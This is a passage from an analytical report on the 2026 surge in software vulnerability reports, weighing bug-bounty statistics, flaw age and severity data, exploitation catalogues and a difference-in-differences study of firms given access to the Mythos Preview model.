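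The flood of invented problems stopped, but the number of reports rose again. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that the share confirmed was back to 15 to 16% or slightly higher.

| Period | Reward | Reports per month | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to autumn 2024 | Yes | About 7 | 15% | 19% |
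| 2025 | Yes | About 15 | About 5% | Not published |
| Spring 2026 | No | About 30 | 15–16% | About 43% |

The 43% is Stenberg's average for 2026 before November. At that rate, nearly 60% of reports described a real problem of some kind, up from about 35% in the bounty's first years.

The end of the rewards could explain why the confirmed share recovered, but not why the number of real vulnerabilities rose. In 2025 curl received roughly 180 reports, of which 9 were real vulnerabilities. If 70% of the other reports had stopped when the rewards ended, the confirmed share would have returned to about 15% without anyone finding more flaws, but the total would have dropped to about 60 reports a year. Instead the total doubled to 360 reports a year. A confirmed share of 15.5% then means about 56 real vulnerabilities a year, six times as many as in 2025.

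Removing a reward should discourage careful finders as well as guessers, so the end of payments is a poor explanation for the sixfold rise in real finds that followed. Something else must have made flaws easier to find or reporting them more attractive.

Better models are one possible explanation. The timing fits, since Stenberg dates the change to March, a month after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Few of curl's reporters can have had access to Mythos Preview then, so the models in question were publicly available. Better software around the models, more people searching for vulnerabilities and more publicity for AI finds could also explain the change.

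curl's figures can't show how sudden the improvement was. The project took its reports on GitHub in February and returned to HackerOne in March, so the change of quality falls just where the series is interrupted. HackerOne also tightened its rules on AI-assisted reports in 2026, which may have kept some bad ones away from curl.

When Stenberg asked on social media, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Django and Wireshark, said they had seen the same trend. He calls the poll unscientific, and projects without a surge had less reason to answer. But the 27 projects can't all have ended a bounty in January, as curl did, so curl's decision probably isn't the main cause of the surge.

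### The 76% rise at HackerOne

The most quoted industry-wide figure is a 76% rise in submissions with a steady valid share near 25%. It comes from HackerOne, which used it in a press release of 21 April 2026 to introduce a product for checking reports. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, by HackerOne co-founder Rice, reports a record 46,947 submissions in March 2026. The 76% rise implies about 26,700 a year earlier, so valid reports would have risen from about 6,700 to 11,700.

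A steady share of valid reports is hard to interpret. More people using the same tools would produce it, at least at first. So would a better model, if the extra vulnerabilities it found happened to be offset by a growing number of bad reports.

HackerOne's annual totals also don't fit easily with a 76% rise in real flaws that continued after March. HackerOne (2026) counts 92,194 valid reports from July 2025 to June 2026, only 9% more than the 84,900 in the previous edition, HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026*. If March, April, May and June had each brought 11,700 valid reports, the other eight months would have averaged about 5,700, a fifth below the previous year's average. Many spring reports may still have been waiting for a decision at the end of June, or the two publications may define "valid" differently.

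The average hides a large difference between kinds of target. Reports of flaws in source code, which a language model can search for without access to a running system, tripled in the same year. A rise like this can go unnoticed in a total made up mostly of other categories.

Payouts grew about as slowly as valid reports, from $81 million to $89.1 million. The average payout per valid report was $954 in the earlier edition and $966 in the later one. If flaws had suddenly become much easier to find, customers had not yet cut their bounties much.

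### Other programmes in 2025 and 2026

In March, by contrast, submissions to the rival platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled in three weeks, and most were false alarms or poor AI output, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The two platforms have different customers and may filter reports at different stages, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat either as typical.

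Some individual programmes grew even faster. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* reports that the software company received over 1,390 submissions in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined and at least four times the average rate of those two years. Elastic responded by building an AI system that assesses each report for $2 and agrees with human reviewers 85% of the time. As such systems spread, large numbers of bad reports will delay the good ones less.

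Google's bug bounty payouts rose before the surge of 2026. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* gives a total of over $17 million, over 40% more than in 2024, paid to more than 700 researchers. About a sixth of the money went to reports from four invitation-only events, one of which, on cloud services, paid $1.6 million for 130 reports. Payouts depend heavily on decisions to hold such events and on a few expensive finds.

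*Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers. *Microsoft paid $20 million to security researchers in biggest-ever bug bounty payout* (Endicott, 2026) attributes the record partly to AI tools and mentions cloud services among the targets. Flaws in cloud services often get no CVE record, so payouts can reveal activity that the CVE list misses.

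The best direct measurement of AI use comes from Wordfence, a WordPress security company that runs a bug bounty. In late November 2025, it began asking everyone who reported a flaw whether they had used AI. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 16% in the first full week to about 66% by spring. Over roughly the same months, the share of CVE records crediting AI stayed below 3%. This suggests that AI's role was growing while most finders left it out of their credits. Some of Wordfence's increase may come from people becoming more willing to admit to using AI, but that could hardly explain a fourfold rise.

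Wide use of AI doesn't by itself explain why reports are good or bad. In 2025, when curl confirmed only one report in twenty, HackerOne received more than 1,100 reports from autonomous AI agents, and nearly half were valid, according to its report *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*. Lbath and colleagues cite an even better result for the company XBOW, whose agent had sent 1,060 reports by June 2025. Programmes had closed 886 of them and judged 72% of those genuine. Even with similar models, a team that checks its agent's output gets a much higher confirmed share than someone who pastes in a chatbot's guess, so the confirmed share partly measures how careful people are.

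### Pauses, price cuts and required proof

Programmes changed their rules so often in 2026 that few of their series are comparable from one end of the year to the other.

| Date in 2026 | Programme | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | curl | Ends all rewards |
| March | Google's open-source bounty | Requires stronger proof for some reports |
| By early April | Internet Bug Bounty | Pauses submissions |
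| Spring | Google's Chrome and Android bounties | Cuts standard Chrome rewards, raises top Android rewards |
| May | GitHub | Asks for a working demonstration and changes rewards for low-risk finds |
| July | GitHub | Splits its bounty into a public and a private scheme |
| 1 October | Google's open-source bounty | Closes to most new reports until 2027 |
| October | Microsoft | Starts classing reports as "Complete" or "Not Complete" |

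Starting in 2012, the Internet Bug Bounty paid people who reported flaws in widely used open-source software, including curl. CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026) puts the program's total rewards at more than $1.5 million. When the program stopped paying, many projects lost a reward for reporting flaws at the same time, so a later fall in their reports wouldn't mean that flaws had become scarce.

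Requiring proof makes guessing more work and should increase the confirmed share even if the tools stay the same. Lbath and colleagues found two bounty programmes that had adopted such a rule, Google's and GitHub's, but no measurement of its effect. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) describes how Google began in March to ask for evidence, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, for some reports. But six months later Google suspended the programme because of automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. The rule may also deter people who work without AI more than those who use it. Stenberg writes that producing a working demonstration used to be a hard part of the job and now takes "a prompt or two".

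Stenberg said in the same autumn that curl had practically stopped receiving invented reports. Google still offered between $100 and $31,337 per flaw, while curl offered nothing. This fits the idea that paying for reports attracts guesses, but the programmes differ in other ways. Google may also count a real bug with no security impact as "not valid".

Google's new bug bounty rewards reflect what the company thinks AI can find. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that the base reward for a memory flaw in Chrome fell to $500 and that some rewards are now a tenth of their former size. A complete attack on Chrome still earns up to $250,000. For Android, Google prioritized flaws that AI tools have more trouble finding and raised the top reward from $1 million to $1.5 million. Lower rewards for ordinary flaws, alongside unchanged or higher rewards for the hardest attacks, are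 indirect evidence that AI had made ordinary flaws easier to find. They don't show when that happened, and Google may simply have wanted fewer reports. Google expected its total payouts to rise in 2026 despite the cuts.

### What duplicate reports can measure

If two teams search the same code independently and keep finding the same flaws, there probably aren't many left within their reach. Biologists use this idea to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch already have a mark. For flaws, the capture-recapture estimate is

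*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that the two teams find and *m* is the number that both find. Suppose the first team finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 12 are the same. The first team has found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If the second team's finds are representative, the first team has found 40% of all the flaws, so there are about 100. Together they have found 58, which leaves 42. With only 3 in common, the estimate would be 400.

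The formula assumes that the teams work independently, that every flaw is equally easy to find, and that nobody adds or fixes flaws in the meantime. When two people run the same model, they break the first assumption, and the formula underestimates the stock of flaws. The same happens when finders all look for mistakes similar to one that a project has just announced.

Unequal difficulty can distort the result far more. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 900 hard ones, and two independent teams each find half of the easy flaws and 1% of the hard ones. Each team finds 59, with about 25 in common, so the formula gives 139 flaws instead of 1,000. That estimate is roughly the number of flaws that current tools find easily. A model that could find the hard ones would then discover hundreds of flaws in code that had seemed to have few left.

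Duplicates can also help compare two models. Suppose an old model finds 30 flaws in some code and a new one finds 120 on the same budget, with 27 in common. The new model has found 90% of the flaws the old one found, but the old one has found only 23% of the flaws the new one found, which is good evidence of a real gain. If only five were in common, the two models might be searching different parts of the code.

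The standard estimate of rediscovery, which Lbath and colleagues cite, is 5.7% a year. It comes from a 2017 study of privately held flaws by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. At that rate, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw during a 90-day disclosure period is about 1.4%, and half of all secret flaws would still be secret after about twelve years.

Evidence from 2026 suggests a higher rate of duplicate reports. Lee, in *Navigating the AI Wave*, says that HackerOne's programmes get more duplicates when open-source code is in scope, because several researchers run AI scanners on the same code. Stenberg describes very detailed duplicates at curl that people couldn't have written unaided. Neither gives a rate, and many of the duplicates on Anthropic's own list may be bugs that Anthropic itself found more than once.

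Chance could explain why three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks. At the old rate, the probability that two more parties find a particular flaw within six weeks of the first is about 1 in 44,000, so the roughly 90,000 CVE records from the first ten months of 2026 should include about two such cases. Coincidences are also more likely in popular software, which attracts more searchers than average. A proper estimate would need the dates, finders and tools for all duplicates in a programme. HackerOne must hold the dates and finders for thousands of programmes, so it could publish at least a yearly rate of duplicates.

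### Reasons to wait and reasons to hurry

Someone who finds a flaw can sell it privately instead of reporting it, for example to a broker or a government that wants to use it in attacks. The buyer needs the flaw to stay unfixed, so it won't appear in bug bounty statistics or the CVE list until someone else finds it or notices an attack. Google pays its highest rewards for the kinds of attack that such buyers would also want.

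A secret flaw loses its value when somebody else reports it. If others report 5.7% of secret flaws each year, that takes about 17 years on average. If AI tools led to 10% being found and reported each month, the average would fall to ten months. Owners of secret flaws would have good reason to use, sell or report them soon. If many chose to report, the CVE count would rise even though the owners had found the flaws years earlier. Outsiders don't know how many secret flaws people hold, so it's hard to say whether such reports have contributed to the 2026 rise.

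Ordinary finders also worry about coming second. Bounties usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, so finders who expect competition will report sooner and check less. Submissions would then arrive earlier, and a smaller share would be confirmed, even if the tools stayed the same. Competition may also send finders to less crowded targets, as when outside researchers moved away from the Glasswing firms' code.

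AI companies also have a reason to report vulnerabilities because finds advertise their products. XBOW publicised its climb to the top of a HackerOne ranking. Lbath and colleagues also cite Tenzai, which advertises a first place among HackerOne's disclosure programmes, where finders usually earn no money. Such companies can afford to spend far more on a search than any bounty would pay. Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 reports in November, when curl had paid nothing for nine months. Lower bounties therefore limit searching less than they would if finders had to live on them. A burst of reports may reflect a company's marketing plans as much as its latest model.

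## Age, severity and exploitation of the flaws found

Bounties, looser counting rules and advertising can lead people to report more flaws, but they don't make a well-hidden flaw easier to find. The kind of flaw found can therefore be more informative than the number of flaws. If experts have searched a program for ten years and somebody then finds a serious flaw that was there all along, extra reporting alone probably doesn't explain the discovery.

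### How to date a flaw

The year in an identifier such as CVE-2026-1731 only shows when somebody reserved or assigned the identifier, and the flaw may be many years older, as Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat* points out. To date a flaw, one has to find out when it entered the code.

The simplest way to estimate a flaw's age is to find the earliest version that contains it and look up when that version was released. Lbath and colleagues define age as the time from the release that introduced the flaw to its fix. This method depends on an accurate list of affected versions. If a maintainer doesn't check old versions and lists everything before the fix as affected, the flaw looks as old as the program.

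A more precise method is to check the project's record of code changes for when the lines altered by the fix were last changed. This fails if the fix only adds a missing check, because there is no faulty line to trace. Later tidying of the code can also hide the original change. Even with a full history, a flaw can have more than one possible starting date. The FFmpeg flaw that Mythos Preview found goes back to a mistake made in 2003 but only became a vulnerability in 2010, so its age is 23 or 16 years, depending on which date is used.

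### Flaws at least ten years old

Lbath and colleagues worked out the age of flaws in the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases. From July to October 2026, critical and high-severity flaws at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025.

Much of the rise in old severe flaws reflects the general rise in records. Epoch AI's total for those four months averages about 13,500 records a month, 3.4 times the 2025 average. The share of records rated severe also grew, so the number of severe records rose about 4.1-fold. The growth factor for old severe flaws was therefore 1.5 to 2.7 times that for all severe flaws. Among all the records that Lbath and colleagues could date, the share of old flaws rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points.

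In the invented project, about 9% of the flaws that the old model finds are at least ten years old. A model five times as good at finding the same flaws finds five times as many old ones, but their share in the first month is still 9%. If the new model can also find the 2,000 hard flaws, the share rises to 30%. The real increase is smaller, but it is in the direction that new reach would produce. A falling share would have been evidence against new reach, because it would have meant that most of the extra finds were recent mistakes.

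Finders could also have raised the share by turning to old code that nobody had searched properly. APNIC's summary of FIRST's June update says that many open-source projects "are only now receiving sustained scrutiny". This explanation is weaker for the kernel, because the fuzzing system syzbot seemed to be running out of old bugs it could reach by 2022. A new supply of old, severe kernel flaws suggests that people were searching in a different way, but it doesn't show which model they used or how much they spent.

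The evidence covers only part of software. Lbath and colleagues know the age of most kernel flaws but of only 2 to 3% of the others, or at most about 2,700 of the records from the first ten months of 2026. Some recent kernel records had no severity score yet, so the number of old, severe kernel flaws may still rise.

So far the old flaws don't seem to be running out. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence unit, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Lbath and colleagues found no sign of this by October in the code they could date.

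### A larger share of severe flaws

The share of records rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% for July–October 2026. If people had mainly been adding trivial flaws to the CVE list, this share should have fallen. Epoch AI's data show a similar rise, from 49% in March to 56% in July.

The rise also holds within the same types of vulnerability and the same issuers, so a shift towards issuers that give high scores doesn't explain it. With the issuers of 2025 held fixed, the shares were as follows:

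| Period | Rated critical or high |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 38% |
| 2024 | 42% |
| 2025 | 46% |
| July to October 2026 | 57% |

The share was already growing by 4 percentage points a year before 2026. At that pace it would have reached about 51% by late summer, so only about 6 points of the 11-point increase are beyond the earlier trend.

Changes in scoring could account for some of these points. vFeed's *Threat Intelligence Newsletter* (2026) found CVSS version 4 scores in about 28% of new records in August. Version 4 uses a different formula, so it can score the same flaw differently. Lbath and colleagues use the issuer's own score where there is one, and issuers may have come to give high scores more readily over the years.

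Selective publication could have the same effect. Maintainers with too many reports may deal with the severe ones first and leave the rest. If the flaws hadn't changed, issuers would have had to leave out a third of the less severe ones to raise the share of severe flaws from 46% to 56%. Selection on that scale seems unlikely at GitHub, which kept granting over 90% of requests for identifiers, unless maintainers had stopped requesting them for minor flaws.

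AI-credited records give no sign that AI finds are especially severe. Lbath and colleagues found that throughout 2026, the share rated critical or high was about the same for these records as for others from the same issuers. This comparison is of limited use because most AI finds probably carry no AI credit. If AI also found many of the flaws in the other records, the two groups would look alike whatever AI's effect on severity.

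The results for single projects are mixed. METR observes that higher-severity categories have generally accelerated less, which seems to conflict with their rising share in the full list. METR's data end in early August and come from a handful of projects and databases, which may explain the difference. In curl, the share of low-severity flaws fell from 7 of 9 in 2025 to 22 of 36 in 2026. But 12 of the 15 AI-marked flaws in 2026 were low-severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve.

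Google uses a much stricter category. According to Greig, it calls a flaw high-risk if attackers could exploit it reliably, usually on a wide scale, without facing a major obstacle. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that such disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. They grew 2.7-fold while all disclosures in Google's count grew 2.1-fold, but high-risk flaws still made up only 3% of the total. Google attributes the increase to a wider range of affected vendors and to vendors publishing in concentrated batches. These batches make comparing two single months unreliable.

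Google also found that AI-discovered flaws were more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely, according to SecurityWeek. The choice of software to search may partly explain this, as with the many memory flaws in Verma's set of AI discoveries.

### Exploited flaws grew more slowly, except in Google's count

Attackers use only a small fraction of all published flaws. Several organisations catalogue the flaws for which there is evidence of an attack, but their totals differ widely. For the first half of 2026, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts 239 exploited flaws in Flashpoint's own catalogue and 82 in CISA's, while VulnCheck's has 495.

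In Garrity, in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's figure is 10% higher than in the previous six months. CVE records grew by 45% over the same period. Talos made a similar comparison with CISA's catalogue in October, and Google's count allows a third:

| Catalogue | Comparison | Exploited flaws | All disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 with second half of 2025 | +10% | +45% |
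| CISA | October 2026 with a year earlier | +37% | +105% |
| Google | Monthly rate, January to August 2026 with 2025 | +67% | About +79% |

Google counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, against 127 in all of 2025. The last figure in Google's row comes from Epoch AI's series. By Google's count, exploitation grew almost as fast as disclosure, which conflicts with the other two catalogues. The conflict with VulnCheck may arise because its data omit July and August, which Google's include, but this doesn't explain the conflict with CISA's later figure.

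Most of the increase in Google Threat Intelligence Group's count of exploited flaws came from flaws that attackers first used after a patch was public. These rose from an average of about 2.5 a month in 2025 to about 7 in 2026, while zero-days, which the group defines as flaws used before a patch was public, rose from 8 to 11. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using language models to compare a program before and after a patch, work out what the patch fixed, and attack machines that don't have it yet. This takes skill in writing exploits, but the attackers don't have to discover the flaw themselves.

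Like the CVE list, catalogues of exploited flaws can also grow for administrative reasons. Garrity links the rise in exploited flaws from 2024 onwards to companies beginning to assign CVE identifiers to WordPress plugin flaws on a large scale. Flaws in content management systems such as WordPress made up a third of VulnCheck's entries in the first half of 2026.

A fairer comparison follows each group of new records for the same length of time. About 200 of the CVE records published in the first half of 2026 had evidence of exploitation within 31 days, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. If early exploitation had grown as fast as the number of records, the 2026 figure would have been close to 290.

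Attackers exploited AI-found flaws no more often than other flaws. Garrity combined VulnCheck's list of flaws found by Anthropic with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws on the combined list, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% of all flaws. With only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%, and many of the flaws were so new that attackers had had little time to exploit them.

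### The time from disclosure to attack

Attacks don't clearly follow disclosure any sooner than before. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record. From 2022 onwards, the yearly median delay before CISA listed them stayed between two and five days. Each year, 24 to 30% of these flaws were listed by the day of their record, with no trend. Public exploit code appeared slightly later in 2026 than before, a median of 5 days after the record instead of 1 or 2.

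VulnCheck's figures on how quickly attackers exploit flaws are mixed. The median time from publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. This median includes attacks on flaws that are years old, so it can fall because attackers used fewer old flaws, even if they were no faster with new ones. Over the same period, the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. That may only be a return to normal, since Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* gives 23.6% for 2024. The number of these flaws fell from an average of 128 per half-year in 2025 to about 116 in the first half of 2026.

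The gap between a patch and the first attack was already shrinking before language models were finding flaws in real software, so it is easy to credit AI with too much of the change. Lbath and colleagues cite estimates by the security company Mandiant that the average gap fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. For 2025, Mandiant estimates minus 7 days, meaning that the first attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

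### Why more flaws have not brought as many more attacks

Defenders may have found the flaws first, and Microsoft's releases fit this reading well. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) counts 1,415 vulnerabilities in the October release, compared with about 100 a month before June. Attackers had already exploited one of the 1,415, and three of the 975 in the September release. If vendors found most of the new flaws by searching their own code, a fix is ready when the public first hears of a flaw.

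Finding a flaw before attackers do doesn't help people who haven't installed the fix. In February, BeyondTrust disclosed a flaw that an AI agent from Hacktron AI had found without human help. Greig reports that Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days, and five more groups within a week.

Attackers may also lag behind. Only selected organisations had access to Mythos Preview in the first half of the year, and GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that came close to it in writing browser exploits, appeared in August. Catalogues add to the delay, because evidence of an attack often surfaces months after publication. Lbath and colleagues mention confirmed cases of attackers using AI agents, but cite no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to such agents.

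Finally, the catalogues may miss attacks. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching, more precision* describes CISA's catalogue as conservative and limited to what US federal agencies can see. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that issuers published more than 100 CVE records in November for OpenEMR, a free program for managing medical records. VulnCheck had set up vulnerable copies of the program as bait, and attackers began using five of the flaws within 24 hours of their CVE assignment. VulnCheck recorded over 1,000 attacks on the copies in 23 days, but none of the flaws was in CISA's catalogue. However, missed attacks could hide a rise only if the catalogues were missing a growing share of all attacks.

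It's also possible that attackers never lacked flaws. If they already had more than they could use, a larger supply would change little.

Slow growth in exploitation is therefore not evidence against a capability jump among defenders, because such a jump wouldn't be expected to increase attacks. It is evidence against attackers having made wide use of a similar jump by mid-2026, since the number of flaws attacked before or soon after publication barely changed. It is too early to tell for the second half of the year. Lbath and colleagues allow at least 104 days for attacks to appear, so the comparison can't include all of October's records until mid-February 2027.

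## Separating a better model from more spending

Project Glasswing gave its partners a new model, Mythos Preview, and a large budget at the same time. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and another $4 million to open-source security organisations. Either the model or the money could have caused the surge in the partners' disclosures.

Carlini and colleagues presented Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding flaws and exploiting them. In a June 2026 essay on whether such claims were overhyped, Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that nobody could tell how much better it was at finding them on a fixed budget.

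### Seven months ahead at writing exploits

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the linear trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released two weeks later, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

In some earlier comparisons, the two models performed about equally. According to Epoch AI, this was partly because testers had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, while Glasswing partners got a much stronger one in April. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several tests, which hid the difference between them.

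The lead is largest on tests of exploit writing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these. In the first, models get 300 turns to attack 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview used 21 of the flaws to run its own code, and no other model with the same software did so with any of them. In the second, with 898 known flaws and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and Claude Opus 4.6 15 times. Models given equal turns or hours can still differ in cost, but a difference in price could hardly explain a tenfold gap.

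Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code that could still separate the best models, so it looked at disclosures instead. High and critical records from its 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI didn't count this as proof of a jump, because the credits could have paid for the same finds with earlier models. It also pointed to the model's single confirmed find in curl.

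Epoch AI suspected that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery came mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. The severity claim has some support, since Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. The claim about false alarms is less convincing for memory errors, which a crash detector can confirm. Lbath and colleagues report that independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 Mythos Preview findings, but Opus 4.6 had already done well by this measure. Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 bugs they sent to Mozilla from Opus 4.6 were real, although most were not vulnerabilities.

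### Recognising a flaw and finding one

AISLE, the company that had found many of the flaws in OpenSSL and curl, argued that much smaller models could do a good part of the work. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models the functions containing two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted the flaw in FreeBSD's file-sharing code, including a model that costs $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and one model worked out the whole problem while another worked out part of it.

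Critics reply that recognising a flaw in a selected passage is easier than finding it in a whole codebase. Fort accepts that the tests don't show unaided discovery, but argues that good software around the model can select the passages.

False alarms are a serious obstacle to this plan. Fort also showed six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each, and they wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which ten contain a flaw. A model that flags all ten but also two thirds of the sound functions would produce about 6,700 reports, and one in 670 would be right. Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, there would be ten false reports for each real one. (A repaired function looks a lot like a flawed one, so the rate for ordinary code is probably lower than two thirds.)

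AISLE later built a scanner that searches whole codebases without anyone picking out passages. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that models of the same small size again detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests. The scanner also found new FreeBSD bugs that maintainers confirmed, and possible bugs in OpenBSD that had not been confirmed. The critics' reply is therefore weak for the FreeBSD flaw, which was fairly simple, but still reasonable for subtle ones. AISLE sells a search system that works with many models, so it benefits commercially if people believe the system matters more than the model.

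Fort writes that a thousand adequate detectives will find more bugs than one brilliant detective would. If that is right, a large enough budget could have produced the 2026 surge without Mythos Preview.

### How difference-in-differences works

Mosk approached the question by comparing firms that had the model with firms that did not. The method, called difference-in-differences, has three steps:

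1. Measure how much disclosures changed at the firms with access.
2. Measure how much they changed over the same months at firms without access.
3. Credit access only with the difference between the two changes.

The average Glasswing firm published 29 vulnerabilities a month in the six months before access and 116 a month afterwards, a fourfold rise. Chinese firms' combined total rose 23%, from 157 a month to 193. If the Glasswing firms' disclosures would also have risen 23% without access, then access raised them to about 3.2 times what they would have been.

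The method assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the programme, even if they differed at the start. Nobody can observe this, so researchers can only check whether the groups grew at similar rates beforehand and whether other comparisons give a similar result.

### What Mosk found

The main analysis covers October 2025 to September 2026 and compares 13 Glasswing firms (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's terms had barred the Chinese firms from all its models since September 2025. Mosk estimates that access raised disclosures by about 120%, with a 95% interval from 46% to 229%.

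The main estimate is lower than the 3.2-fold figure because it gives each firm the same weight, while Google and Microsoft published two thirds of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities from June to September. When Mosk gives more weight to firms with more vulnerabilities, the estimate is 3.1-fold. Mosk also converts the 120% into about 36 extra disclosures per firm per month by applying the typical proportional rise to a firm of average size, but the actual average rose by 86.

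| Comparison | Estimated effect on disclosures |
|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms (main estimate) | +120% |
| Same, weighted towards firms with many vulnerabilities | +211% |
| Same, without Google | +100% |
| Only the 27 best-known Chinese firms | About +90% |
| Glasswing firms allowed their own trend since 2024 | +99% |
| Pretended launch in April 2025 | −3% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, until May 2026 | +40% |

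The pretend launch is a placebo test. If the method had found an effect in a year when nothing happened, we couldn't trust its result for 2026. It found almost no effect.

Mosk also ran an event study, which estimates the effect separately for each month, relative to two months before access. Three to six months before access, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, though the monthly estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate trend. The Glasswing firms were 43% ahead in the month before access, 27% and 68% ahead in the first two months with it, and 62 to 189% ahead after that.

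These monthly figures help explain why the comparison with large non-Chinese firms gives only 40%. That comparison has to stop in May, because Anthropic extended the programme in June and some of those firms may have joined. In the first two months of access, the lead over Chinese firms was not much larger than 40% either. The two headline estimates may therefore differ mostly because they cover different months.

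High-impact vulnerabilities rose by about 150%, so the extra disclosures weren't mainly trivial. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, roughly doubled, and more fuzzing could not have produced that increase. Memory errors rose by about as much. Flaws present in many releases, which Mosk uses as a rough sign of age, rose by only 79%. If a model had found old flaws that earlier tools could not reach, that category should have risen more than the rest, but the estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference.

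Vendors took no longer than before to fix the flaws that the Zero Day Initiative reported to them. This comparison includes only flaws that vendors fixed and disclosed, so it can't show how many others were waiting to be fixed or disclosed.

Mosk followed 7,237 researchers and teams whom vendors or other sources had credited in 2024, and estimates that outsiders who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it. These outsiders kept working. The drop per person was small, about one flaw every two years for researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code. Part of the drop may continue a drift that began in 2025.

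The share of Glasswing vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change significantly compared with the large non-Chinese firms, so the share fell mainly because the Glasswing firms published many more flaws that attackers weren't using. The counts are small, so attacks could still have risen or fallen moderately.

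### What the firms received besides the model

Mosk's design measures the effect of joining Glasswing, which gave firms credits, help from Anthropic's publicity and a reason for managers to assign engineers to the search. In the formula for vulnerability records, the credits and the better model both raise the chance of finding each flaw. Mosk had no data on firm budgets or staff time.

The credits were large compared with the cost of searching. Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs over OpenBSD, which produced several dozen findings at less than $1,000 each before people checked them. The Glasswing firms published roughly 6,700 more vulnerabilities in six months than they would have at their earlier rate. Credits of $100 million would cover all of these at almost $15,000 each, although the firms shared the credits with more than 40 other organisations.

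But companies such as Google, Microsoft and Apple didn't need Anthropic's credits to pay for a search. They could have spent as much on older models in 2025, so a lack of money is a poor explanation for why their disclosures rose only in 2026. Either searching had become more worthwhile, which points to better models, or the companies had started to take it more seriously. The second is quite possible, since the model attracted so much attention that the chair of the US Federal Reserve warned bank executives about it.

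Access to Mythos Preview can't explain all of the rise in reported flaws. Flaws that the Glasswing firms' own teams found rose from about 4 to 32 per firm per month, which Mosk considers the most direct evidence that access produced new finds. But flaws credited to outsiders rose by more in absolute terms, from 18 to 54. A few of those outsiders may have worked for organisations with access, but finds by individuals with no stated employer also tripled, from 11 to 33, and independent researchers had only public models. Most of the new outside finds came from people who had no credited finds in 2024, so the spread of public tools probably contributed a lot to the rise.

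Chinese firms could not use Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5 either, and Mosk cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best Chinese models were four to seven months behind American ones on cyber tasks. The main estimate therefore includes some of the benefit of American models in general. The comparison with large non-Chinese firms mostly avoids this problem, but outside researchers moved from the Glasswing firms' code to other vendors' code. This raised those vendors' counts and would make the effect of access look too small.

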